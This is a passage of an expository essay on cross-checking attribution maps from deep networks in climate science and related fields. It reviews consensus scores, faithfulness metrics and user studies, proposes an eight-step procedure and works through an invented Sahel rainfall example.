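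The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that two of these three agreeing methods are closely related. The researchers calculated Integrated Gradients from gradients at six points on the path from a map of zeros to the actual map. They estimated SHAP with a "gradient explainer", which also collects gradients on the way from a baseline, using 1,000 random training maps as baselines. The two calculations therefore differ mainly in the baseline. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, but it uses the same zero baseline as Integrated Gradients. All three methods also explain the same network, which averages the output of five copies trained from different starting weights.

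It seems fair to count these methods as about two. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the hotspots come from noisy gradients or the block size. It can't rule out an effect of the zero baseline on occlusion and Integrated Gradients, although SHAP's different baselines make this less likely. It also can't show whether another network, equally good at the task, would have the same hotspots.

The researchers judged the maps from the three methods to be "largely similar" but didn't measure how similar they were. They did measure agreement between occlusion maps from different datasets. The map from observation-based rainfall had a correlation of 0.78 with the map from the original set of simulations and 0.89 with the map from a collection of 20 climate models. They could easily have calculated similar figures for the three methods.

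A referee listed several weaknesses of occlusion and suggested trying SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which is why the paper includes them. There is therefore less reason to worry that the researchers picked methods that fitted their expectations.

The network seems to have used bigger short-term swings in rainfall as a sign of warming, because unusually wet and unusually dry conditions in the hotspots both raised the estimated temperature. The methods might all have been tracing the change in rainfall instead, since larger inputs tend to get larger scores, and the places where the swings grew most over the period resemble the hotspots. But if the network had no consistent response to these swings, it should have produced both positive and negative scores, which would tend to cancel in the trend.

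The researchers also ran occlusion on a linear model and got a noisy map that didn't match the changes in rainfall. So occlusion doesn't produce the hotspots from the rainfall data alone. This test is weak, though, because a linear model can't treat wet and dry extremes as evidence for the same thing. A network with random weights would have been a better comparison.

Their best check, which used no attribution method, was to split the rainfall into variations on different timescales and give each part to the network separately. Variations shorter than ten days produced most of the rise in estimated temperature, while those between ten days and a year contributed little. This check could have failed in quite different ways from a heatmap, but it supports only the claim about timescale, not any claim about location.

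The same referee objected that the maps show "patterns in the DL model world" and not physical patterns. Ham and colleagues replied that the scores are physical because they are in degrees Celsius. That doesn't answer the objection, since a network that had learned a spurious association would also produce scores in degrees. Their comparison with rain gauges is a better answer, because no network had processed the gauge data. Those data are evidence about rainfall itself, which several explanations of one network can't provide. The gauges showed larger short-term swings in recent decades in the eastern United States, which lies partly in a hotspot, and no organised trend in the west, which doesn't.

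### Combining explanations to find faults

Researchers can also combine explanations to suggest hypotheses instead of confirming one. In *Aggregating XAI methods for insights into geoscience models*, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) studied FogNet, a deep network that forecasts coastal fog from many layers of weather data. Neighbouring cells in these data are strongly correlated, so the researchers grouped them before explaining the network and tested how much the choice of groups affected the explanations.

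They then used meteorological knowledge to interpret the explanations. Reassuringly, FogNet used layers that capture relationships involved in fog development. But it also relied on layers and spatial patterns associated with the most common type of fog in the data, even when forecasting other types.

Researchers looking only for agreement with the textbook could easily have stopped at the first finding. The patterns of the common type of fog are physically real, so a map that highlights them looks right. Researchers would find the fault only by checking whether those patterns make sense for the particular fog in question. Krell and colleagues treat their interpretations as hypotheses about the model, which is appropriate because the explanations can depend heavily on the grouping.

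### Turning agreement into a score

Several researchers have tried to replace this kind of judgement with a formula that merges many explanations into one. The simplest formulas average the scores or ranks, or count how often each input appears near the top. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, propose a more elaborate one. It first rescales the scores from each method to run from 0 to 1:

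$$A_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

It then gives more weight to explanations of predictions that seem reliable. If a classifier gives a class the probability $p$, the weight is

$$1 - 4p(1 - p)$$

which is 0 for a coin toss ($p = 0.5$), 0.64 for $p = 0.9$ and 1 for complete certainty. For a model that predicts a number, the weight shrinks as the error grows. Methods that explain one case at a time are averaged over all cases, so that they don't outvote methods that give a single score for the whole model.

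The researchers tested the formula on six artificial datasets, in which three or four inputs determined the outcome and 6 to 72 others were noise. They trained six types of model and explained them with methods that included SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance, which shuffles an input and measures how much accuracy falls. WISCA ranked all the relevant inputs at the top in four datasets. Simple averaging and voting also did well on several, while the geometric and harmonic means did badly.

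WISCA's scores were usually close to those of the best individual method for each dataset, which could help someone who doesn't know in advance which method is best. But the test measured whether the consensus recovered the formula behind the data, and a model may have learned something else. Voting did worst on datasets where one of the models had also performed poorly. Banegas-Luna and colleagues take this as a weakness of voting, but it might instead mean that the poor model was relying on noise and the vote correctly reflected this.

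Weighting by reliability has a similar drawback. When a model predicts a number, the cases with the largest errors count least in the consensus, although a scientist looking for faults would most want to understand those cases.

Rescaling can also change what the scores mean. Suppose a method gives three inputs scores of −3, 0 and 3. The formula turns these into 0, 0.5 and 1. The input that strongly lowered the output now appears unimportant, and the input that had no effect appears to have some importance.

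The researchers also tried WISCA on real medical data about cervical cancer risk. For several models, the most important input was the Schiller test, in which a doctor applies iodine to the cervix to reveal abnormal cells. This makes medical sense, but for three of the six models, the consensus also highlighted the patient's identification number. If those models really used the number, they had learned a meaningless shortcut, and the consensus had exposed a serious fault. Banegas-Luna and colleagues note that the number can't be the only explanation, yet they conclude that WISCA explained all three of their real datasets logically.

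Another approach gives more weight to methods that agree with the rest. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) calculates how well each method matches every other one, by comparing either the inputs they rank highest or the cases they treat as similar. A method's average match becomes its confidence score, which is meant to determine its weight in the final ranking.

This is risky if some of the methods are close relatives. Suppose that three methods from one family match each other perfectly, with a score of 1, and that each matches a fourth, unrelated method with a score of 0.2. If every method also matches itself perfectly, the confidence scores are

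$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2}{4} = 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1}{4} = 0.4$$

The fourth method would have a quarter of the weight in a plain average, but here it has only 0.4/2.8, or about 14%. The calculation counts the family's agreement as evidence of reliability, though the three methods may agree only because they compute almost the same thing. It also gives the least weight to the method most likely to reveal an error the three share.

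### Agreeing about a ventilation fan

Methods can agree and still mislead a scientist if the network has learned the wrong thing. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *AGRI-Fidelity*, a study of networks that detect sick chickens from sound recordings. Poultry houses have constant background noise from fans and machinery. If that noise differs between recordings of sick and healthy birds, several networks may learn to use it, and several explanation methods may correctly highlight it. Their agreement then looks reassuring, even though the noise has nothing to do with disease.

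They also object that consensus scores usually don't show whether methods agree more than they would by chance. This matters a lot for climate maps, which tend to highlight a few large areas. If two maps each highlight two of ten ocean regions at random, they will share at least one region 38% of the time.

To measure chance agreement, Madabushi and colleagues trained four types of network and used Integrated Gradients to find the most important times and frequencies in each recording. They counted how many of these points all four networks, or some smaller number of them, shared. They then shifted each network's map by a random amount of time, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and counted again. They repeated this many times and divided the average chance overlap by the actual overlap.

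A constant hum looks the same after any shift, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement counts for nothing. A brief sound is different. Suppose that all $K$ networks highlight the same sound, which takes up a fraction $\rho$ of the recording. After the random shifts, the probability that all their maps overlap at a given moment is $\rho^K$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{\rho^K}{\rho} = \rho^{K-1}$$

For four networks and a half-second cough in a five-second recording, this is 0.001, and the agreement is very unlikely to be chance.

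In one test, the researchers added high-frequency noise to every recording of an unhealthy bird. The networks were 94% to 99% accurate. The ratio stayed close to 1 for 81 of 121 unhealthy recordings, compared with 19 of 139 healthy ones, so the method detected about two-thirds of the recordings with added noise. For those 81 recordings, removing the highlighted sound lowered the networks' confidence by an average of 0.45 to 0.85. The explanations therefore correctly showed what the networks had wrongly learned to use.

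The test treats constant sounds as suspect. But a sick bird might make a constant sound, which the test would wrongly dismiss. The test would also wrongly accept a brief sound that could come from a door staff open only when they visit sick birds.

The random-shift test also can't detect an error that all the explanations share at the same moment. If Integrated Gradients tended to highlight any loud sound, the four maps would line up on every loud sound and the random shifts would break that alignment. The resulting low ratio would rule out coincidence, but not a bias common to all four maps. The researchers used the same explanation method for all four networks so that differences between the maps would reflect the networks, but this leaves the method itself untested. Comparing several methods on one network would have the same problem if all the methods favoured large anomalies.

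### What averaging loses

Averaging makes sense when several results estimate the same quantity with unrelated errors. If SHAP gives slightly different maps each time because it samples at random, the average of many runs is more accurate than any one of them. Averaging makes much less sense when the results come from methods that measure different things.

The earlier example $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, shows what can go wrong.

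| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Input×Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

Both methods give the two inputs scores of equal size, but the second input's scores have opposite signs and average to zero. The separate scores show that the actual value of $x_2$ raised the output and that increasing it would lower the output. A scientist cannot recover either fact from the average. With real data, the two scores would usually also be in different units, such as degrees per millimetre of rain for one and degrees for the other, so adding them would be meaningless. Rescaling would remove the units, but the scores would still measure different things.

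Stegenga distinguishes evidence that conflicts from evidence that is hard to compare because it comes in different forms. When a gradient map and a SHAP map differ, it is often because they are different forms of evidence, so there may be no conflict to settle. When both maps highlight the same region, the analyst learns that the region contributed to this prediction and that a small change there would alter it.

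*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) shows explanations side by side instead of averaging them. Its software displays scores from LIME and two versions of SHAP for the same random forest, a model made of many decision trees, together with the if-then rules extracted from those trees. Users can therefore see where the explanations disagree and investigate. The rules provide a different kind of evidence because they come directly from the model's structure. However, both versions of SHAP estimate Shapley values, so a match across all three sets of scores is weaker evidence than a match across three independent methods. The software also doesn't calculate a measure of agreement, so users judge it by eye, and their expectations can influence what they count as a match.

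## How should a scientist carry out a cross-check?

Showing people several explanations side by side doesn't ensure they will compare them well. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score. SHAP values divided the score among six facts about the applicant. A counterfactual explanation listed the smallest changes that would have produced a better score. A set of curves showed how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

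The curves don't show how much each fact contributed to the actual score, yet all nine interviewees used them to rank the facts by importance. The researchers then put all three explanations on one screen, which gave the interviewees everything they needed to correct their answers. Many still relied on whichever explanation they found most intuitive. One had ranked the facts from the curves, thought the SHAP values agreed, and took this as confirmation that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP values and ignored them.

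Xuan and colleagues next ran a trial with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either SHAP values or curves, with a short note on what they showed. Some could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question. Others had a chatbot that also supplied an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, this time without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of these was "cannot tell from this explanation".

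| Help that people received | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP values | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits and supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With SHAP values, people's accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to about 80% with either chatbot, so they didn't just learn to say "cannot tell" more often. But the chatbot groups spent about 50% longer on the study, so some of the gain may come from practice. No group in the trial received extra explanations without a statement of the limits, so the evidence that extra explanations alone don't help comes from the nine interviews. The researchers haven't tested the chatbot on experts.

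### Seeing the consensus first

Experts can also misuse agreement. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers to check descriptions of features inside a language model. For each feature, the researchers could read passages that activated it and phrases on which descriptions from three other language models agreed.

Two researchers read the passages and formed their own view before seeing the consensus, while the third started with the consensus. For one feature the consensus was "missing", so the third researcher looked for that idea in the passages, found few matches and judged the descriptions inadequate. On a closer look, the researcher found the idea in paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the judgement. This happened with three features. Kim and colleagues call it anchoring and saw no sign of it in the other two researchers. Only one person read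 the consensus first, so the cause could be a personal habit, but looking at the evidence first takes almost no extra effort.

The person who supplies an explanation may also have an interest in what it shows. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou) describes how a bank could switch methods, change a method's settings or rerun a method with a random component until it got a convenient answer. Each answer would be technically correct. In the paper's example, ten algorithms suggest what a rejected loan applicant should change. One found no solution, and the suggestions from the other nine ranged from changing a single fact to changing all 14, including the applicant's sex.

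Goethals and colleagues write about deliberate manipulation, which is probably rare among climate scientists. But a scientist who chooses a map for a paper is also providing an explanation and has something to gain from the choice.

### A procedure in eight steps

These problems suggest the following order of work:

1. Write down the question and the expected map.
2. Fix the baseline.
3. Choose methods from different families.
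4. Test the methods on scrambled networks and on problems with known answers.
5. Check that the methods answer the same question before calling a difference a disagreement.
6. Test the claim by changing the inputs in physically possible ways, or by retraining the network.
7. Have several people read the maps without knowing which method or model made them.
8. Report every map.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. The advice on baselines and method families follows from the mathematics of the methods, and experiments on networks support the technical tests. The steps meant to limit people's bias have weaker support, because no study has tested them on scientists reading attribution maps from their own field.

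### Write down the question and the expected map

A written expectation is harder to adjust after the fact. The rules that Cinà and colleagues propose, each with a condition $A$ and a prediction $B$, are the basis of a test of what they call semantic match. The simplest score is the share of cases meeting the condition that also fit the prediction:

$$P(B \mid A)$$

This treats a near miss like a complete failure, so Cinà and colleagues add two scores. For both, they choose a reference explanation $e_c$ that obeys the rule and measure its distance $d$ from every other explanation $e_i$. The first score is the median distance:

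$$\text{median}_i \; d(e_i, e_c)$$

A small value means that most explanations resemble the reference. The second is the probability that an explanation obeying the rule is closer to the reference than one that doesn't. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

In one experiment, researchers compared two language models that answered questions about short passages. They had trained one only on passages with the answer in the first sentence. In many of that model's explanations, the first sentence received about half of the total SHAP score, compared with about 10% in most of the other model's explanations. The scores clearly distinguished the biased model from the unbiased one.

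In the experiment with big and small shapes, the network was 91.5% accurate, but the three shapes that determined the answer usually received less than half of the total SHAP score. Cinà and colleagues, who used only SHAP, conclude that the network relied on spurious correlations, though they acknowledge that the test assumes the explanations are faithful.

The definitions of the rule and the distance can also almost guarantee a high separation score. If the rule requires at least 10% of the score to fall on a shape, and the distance is the difference in that percentage, explanations that obey the rule will tend to lie closer to one another. Researchers can also adjust how they measure distance. In a test on artificial data, the median distance was 0.20 until the researchers noticed that an input irrelevant to their hypothesis was inflating it. Leaving it out reduced the distance to 0.09.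 The change was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result. A scientist should therefore write down the distance measure along with the rule, and work out how often maps would obey the rule by chance.

### Fix the baseline, then choose the methods

Scientists should choose the baseline to suit the question they wrote down. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that a map can legitimately change with the baseline, but that researchers are at fault if they don't state their baseline or if they present a result that depends on it as the only correct one. Fixing the baseline early also makes it harder to try different ones until a map looks familiar.

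Methods with different names can produce the same scores, so a scientist can't rely on names to pick different methods. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of LRP gives the same scores as Input×Gradient in a common type of network if the network has no constant terms. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a single step also gives those scores, so an analyst who ran all three on such a network with these settings would be counting one calculation three times.

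A more useful set might contain the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. The gradient can help show whether a region is bright only because its anomalies are large, and gradient noise can't affect occlusion. Agreement between very different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between similar ones, but disagreement between them is harder to interpret.

### Test the methods before trusting them

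A scientist can scramble the network to check whether a method's maps depend on what the network learned, and can test the method on a problem with a known answer to see how accurate its maps can be. For real climate data, which have no known answer, *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes scoring each method on five properties.

They trained two networks to identify the decade of a simulated map of annual temperature, using simulations of 1920 to 2080. One was a plain network that treats the map as a list of numbers, and the other was convolutional. They converted each raw score $q$ into a skill score, as weather forecasters do:

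$$S = \frac{q - q_{\text{random}}}{q_{\text{perfect}} - q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $q_{\text{random}}$ is the score of a map of random numbers. A skill of 0 means the method did no better than this map, and a skill of 1 is perfect. The table gives the main results for the plain network, for which the researchers used two measures of each property.

| Property | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
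| Robustness | How little the map changes when the input changes slightly | All methods scored 0.85–0.93 |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing high-scoring grid points changes the prediction | Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP with both signs did best, with scores up to about 0.6 |
| Complexity | Whether a few places hold most of the score | Attribution methods did somewhat better than sensitivity methods on one measure |
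| Localisation | Whether the highest scores fall in a region the user chose | All methods scored low |
| Randomisation | Whether the map changes with the network's weights or the class it explains | Sensitivity methods did best when the weights changed |

The faithfulness and randomisation results were similar for the plain and convolutional networks, but the other results differed. The version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions had the best localisation score on the plain network and the second worst on the convolutional one. Bommer and colleagues therefore advise scientists to decide which properties matter for their task, score the methods on their own network and then choose. For the plain network, they chose the version of LRP that passes back both positive and negative contributions, and suggested adding SmoothGrad because it did better on randomisation.

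High scores don't necessarily mean a map is accurate. A fixed picture that ignored the network would get a perfect score for robustness. Complexity measures whether a map is concise, but a network may use information from the whole input, and a concise map would then leave some of it out.

Localisation scores an explanation by how well it highlights a region the scientist expects to matter, which comes close to rewarding physical-prior bias. Bommer and colleagues chose part of the North Atlantic, where a patch of ocean cools as the planet warms. When every method scored low, they suggested that they might have chosen the wrong region or size. They also acknowledged that the score depends on whether the network learned to use the region, so a low score could be correct if it didn't. Yet they later concluded from the LRP map that the network relied heavily on this region. Localisation is a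 fair test only if the scientist knows independently that the network uses the region, or would accept a low score as evidence that it doesn't.

### Faithfulness scores disagree too

There are many faithfulness scores, and the choice of score can change which method looks best. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when the network is given only the inputs that the explanation selects. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when those inputs are removed. Infidelity measures how badly the explanation's input scores predict the change in output when the inputs change.

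An invented model shows how the first two can conflict. It forecasts a 50% chance of rain if the wind blows in at least one of two neighbouring patches, 100% if there is also moisture, and 0% without wind. Today the wind is blowing in both patches and there is moisture, so the forecast is 100%.

| Explanation selects | Forecast from this input alone | Forecast without this input |
|---|---:|---:|
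| Wind in the first patch | 50% | 100% |
| Moisture | 0% | 50% |

Both scores describe the model correctly, though they rank the wind and the moisture differently. The wind scores higher on sufficiency because it produces more of the forecast on its own. The moisture scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the forecast, while the second patch makes up for the loss of the first.

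Such conflicts also arise in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports them for tabular data. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two scores for language models' written explanations and found that the scores disagreed in 48% of cases on one question-answering test. Written explanations are very different from maps, so scores for climate maps may disagree much more or less often.

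Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, including what an explanation is meant to show and which comparisons test it. They don't think one score is correct for every use. A scientist should measure sufficiency to test whether a region is enough to produce a forecast, and comprehensiveness to test whether the forecast depends on the region. The scientist should choose the score before computing any, because choosing among scores afterwards is no better than choosing among maps.

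### Is it really a disagreement?

Sarpong and Commey propose four checks for methods that seem to disagree:

1. Make sure that both explain the same output and use the same units, such as single grid cells or whole regions.
2. Compare their baselines and what they substitute for a missing input.
3. Measure each method's calculation error by running it again with more samples or steps.
4. Report a disagreement only if everything in the first three checks matches.

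Even the choice of output is easy to get wrong. A network that sorts months into two classes might produce a raw score $z$ and convert it into a probability $p$. The two gradients are related by

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

At $p = 0.999$, the gradient of the probability is about a thousandth of the gradient of the raw score. The two maps have the same pattern, but their values differ greatly in magnitude. With more than two classes, the patterns can differ as well, because each probability depends on the scores of the other classes.

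The protocol follows from the definitions of the methods, but Sarpong and Commey don't test whether it helps people reach better conclusions. They also go too far in saying that when methods use different baselines or other settings, a disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model". For example, a zero gradient and a large Integrated Gradients score can together show that the network's output has levelled off.

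### Test the claim itself

If a map suggests that a forecast depends on the Indian Ocean, a scientist can test this by changing the ocean's temperatures in the input and running the network again. Setting them all to zero may create a state unlike anything in the training data, so it is better to use temperatures from another year with similar conditions elsewhere, although the boundary between the replaced region and its surroundings may still be unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey describe methods that generate the replacement values with a second model trained to produce realistic data, but the scientist must then check that model too.

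A scientist can also remove the highest-scoring inputs, train a new network, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after removing random inputs. This avoids testing the original network on data unlike its training data. Sarpong and Commey regard it as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, though it takes a lot of computation because every comparison requires more training.

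Retraining can still give the wrong answer when inputs are correlated. For example, two patches may have identical temperatures, and the original network may have used only one of them. A new network trained without that patch could use the other and forecast just as well, so the test would wrongly count against a map that correctly highlighted the first patch. Removing correlated patches together avoids this, but the result then applies to the group rather than to each patch.

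### Have people read the maps blind

Particle physicists and cosmologists often hide or disguise their results until they have settled the analysis, so that they can't steer it towards the number they expect. Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter recommended this practice, called blind analysis, to other fields in 2015. A scientist could apply it to attribution maps by removing the labels, using the same colour scale for every map and mixing in maps from untrained networks. Readers would write down what they see before learning where each map came from or what the other readers concluded.

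This use of blind analysis is untested. It may also be hard to keep readers blind, since an experienced reader could recognise a gradient map by its speckle. The maps from untrained networks would still be useful. If readers approve of them about as often as of maps from the trained network, their approval is weak evidence that a map reflects what the network learned.

Using several readers is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In Kim and colleagues' study, each expert labelled some features by hand, and software labelled the rest. The individual experts' results scored between 0.37 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their pooled results scored 0.62, but nearly all of the improvement came from replacing the software's labels with ones an expert had made. Majority voting corrected a net of only nine labels. The researchers also judged accuracy against labels that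 one of them had settled with help from a language model.

### Report every map

The last step is to publish every map computed for the question, including those from abandoned baselines and settings, in a supplement if necessary. Sarpong and Commey have proposed a checklist for papers, which is not an agreed standard but covers much of what should accompany the maps. The items are the model and output, the units and display choices, the baseline, the substitute for missing inputs, the path or sampling scheme, the method's mathematical guarantees, the calculation error, a randomisation test, scores for faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

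The checklist has an important gap: researchers don't have to report how many maps they tried and left out, so they could complete all ten items for one carefully chosen map. The trial by Xuan and colleagues suggests another addition, a caption explaining what the map can't show. It might say, for example, that a bright region isn't necessarily one where warming would raise the forecast. Captions may help less than the chatbots, which responded to people's own questions.

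### Why explain a black box at all?

Some researchers think scientists should spend this effort on building models that don't need post hoc explanations. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued for models that are interpretable from the start and draw on expert knowledge. According to O'Loughlin and colleagues, she objects that many explanation methods show how predictions relate to the inputs without being faithful to the original model.

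O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs. Statistical understanding means knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs. They argue that post hoc explanations can provide at most statistical understanding. Component-level understanding means being able to trace a success or failure to a particular part of the model. For example, when a conventional climate model makes an error, scientists can sometimes trace it to how the model represents clouds.

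They want machine-learning models that allow the same kind of diagnosis. One example is a network with layers designed to make it conserve energy. They acknowledge that even conventional climate models offer only partial understanding, because the models' components interact.

This is good advice when an interpretable model predicts well enough. If the model is a short equation, nobody has to wonder whether an explanation describes it faithfully. But the reader can still misinterpret the equation. Some of the data scientists who missed planted faults in the census data were using an interpretable model.

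A component designed to obey a physical law guarantees only one property of the output. A network with a layer that conserves energy, for example, could still rely on the wrong region of the input. Interpretable components therefore reduce what a cross-check has to cover, but a scientist who needs a complex network still has to check the rest.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher trains a network on climate simulations to predict from May sea-surface temperatures whether the coming rainy season in the Sahel will be wetter than average. The network is right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researcher expects the tropical Atlantic to matter most, because temperatures there affect the position of the rain belt.

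The researcher's written question is why the network forecasts a wet season instead of what it would forecast for an average May, so the baseline is an average May. The rule is that the tropical Atlantic, which covers 15% of the ocean on the map, should receive at least 40% of the total absolute score in at least 70% of correctly forecast wet years. This should happen much less often for untrained copies of the network. The researcher chooses Integrated Gradients, occlusion of whole ocean basins, and the gradient.

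With Integrated Gradients, 82% of the maps meet the 40% threshold, but so do 78% of the maps from untrained copies. The gradient, which doesn't multiply by the anomaly, gives the tropical Atlantic only 16% of its total absolute score. The region therefore seems to be bright in the Integrated Gradients maps mainly because its anomalies are large.

Occlusion then appears to contradict Integrated Gradients. Replacing the tropical Atlantic with its average state lowers the network's raw score by only 0.1 on average, compared with 0.9 for the Indian Ocean. Both methods explain the same output from the same baseline, and running Integrated Gradients with more steps changes nothing. However, Integrated Gradients scores single grid cells, while occlusion scores whole basins. When the researcher adds up the signed Integrated Gradients scores in each basin, the totals are 0.1 for the tropical Atlantic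 and 0.8 for the Indian Ocean. The large positive and negative scores in the Atlantic mostly cancel, so the two methods are consistent.

The researcher next takes 200 wet forecasts and replaces the temperatures in one region at a time with those from another simulated year that is similar outside that region. They also retrain the network, leaving out each region in turn.

| Region | Forecasts reversed by replacing it | Accuracy after retraining without it |
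|---|---:|---:|
| Indian Ocean | 62 of 200 | 61% |
| Tropical Atlantic | 11 of 200 | 71% |
| South Pacific area of similar size | 9 of 200 | 72% |

Three colleagues read 40 unlabelled Integrated Gradients maps, 20 from the trained network and 20 from untrained copies of it. On average, they find 17 of the trained network's maps and 16 of the untrained copies' maps physically reasonable, so their approval is almost no evidence about what the network learned.

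The researcher publishes all the maps, including the first set, which seemed to confirm the expectation, and reports that the network's wet forecasts depend much more on the Indian Ocean than on the tropical Atlantic. Someone who had stopped at the first set would have reported that the network had learned the expected role of the Atlantic. The maps don't show whether the real Indian Ocean has this effect on Sahel rainfall, but the researcher could begin to test that by warming the Indian Ocean in a climate model.
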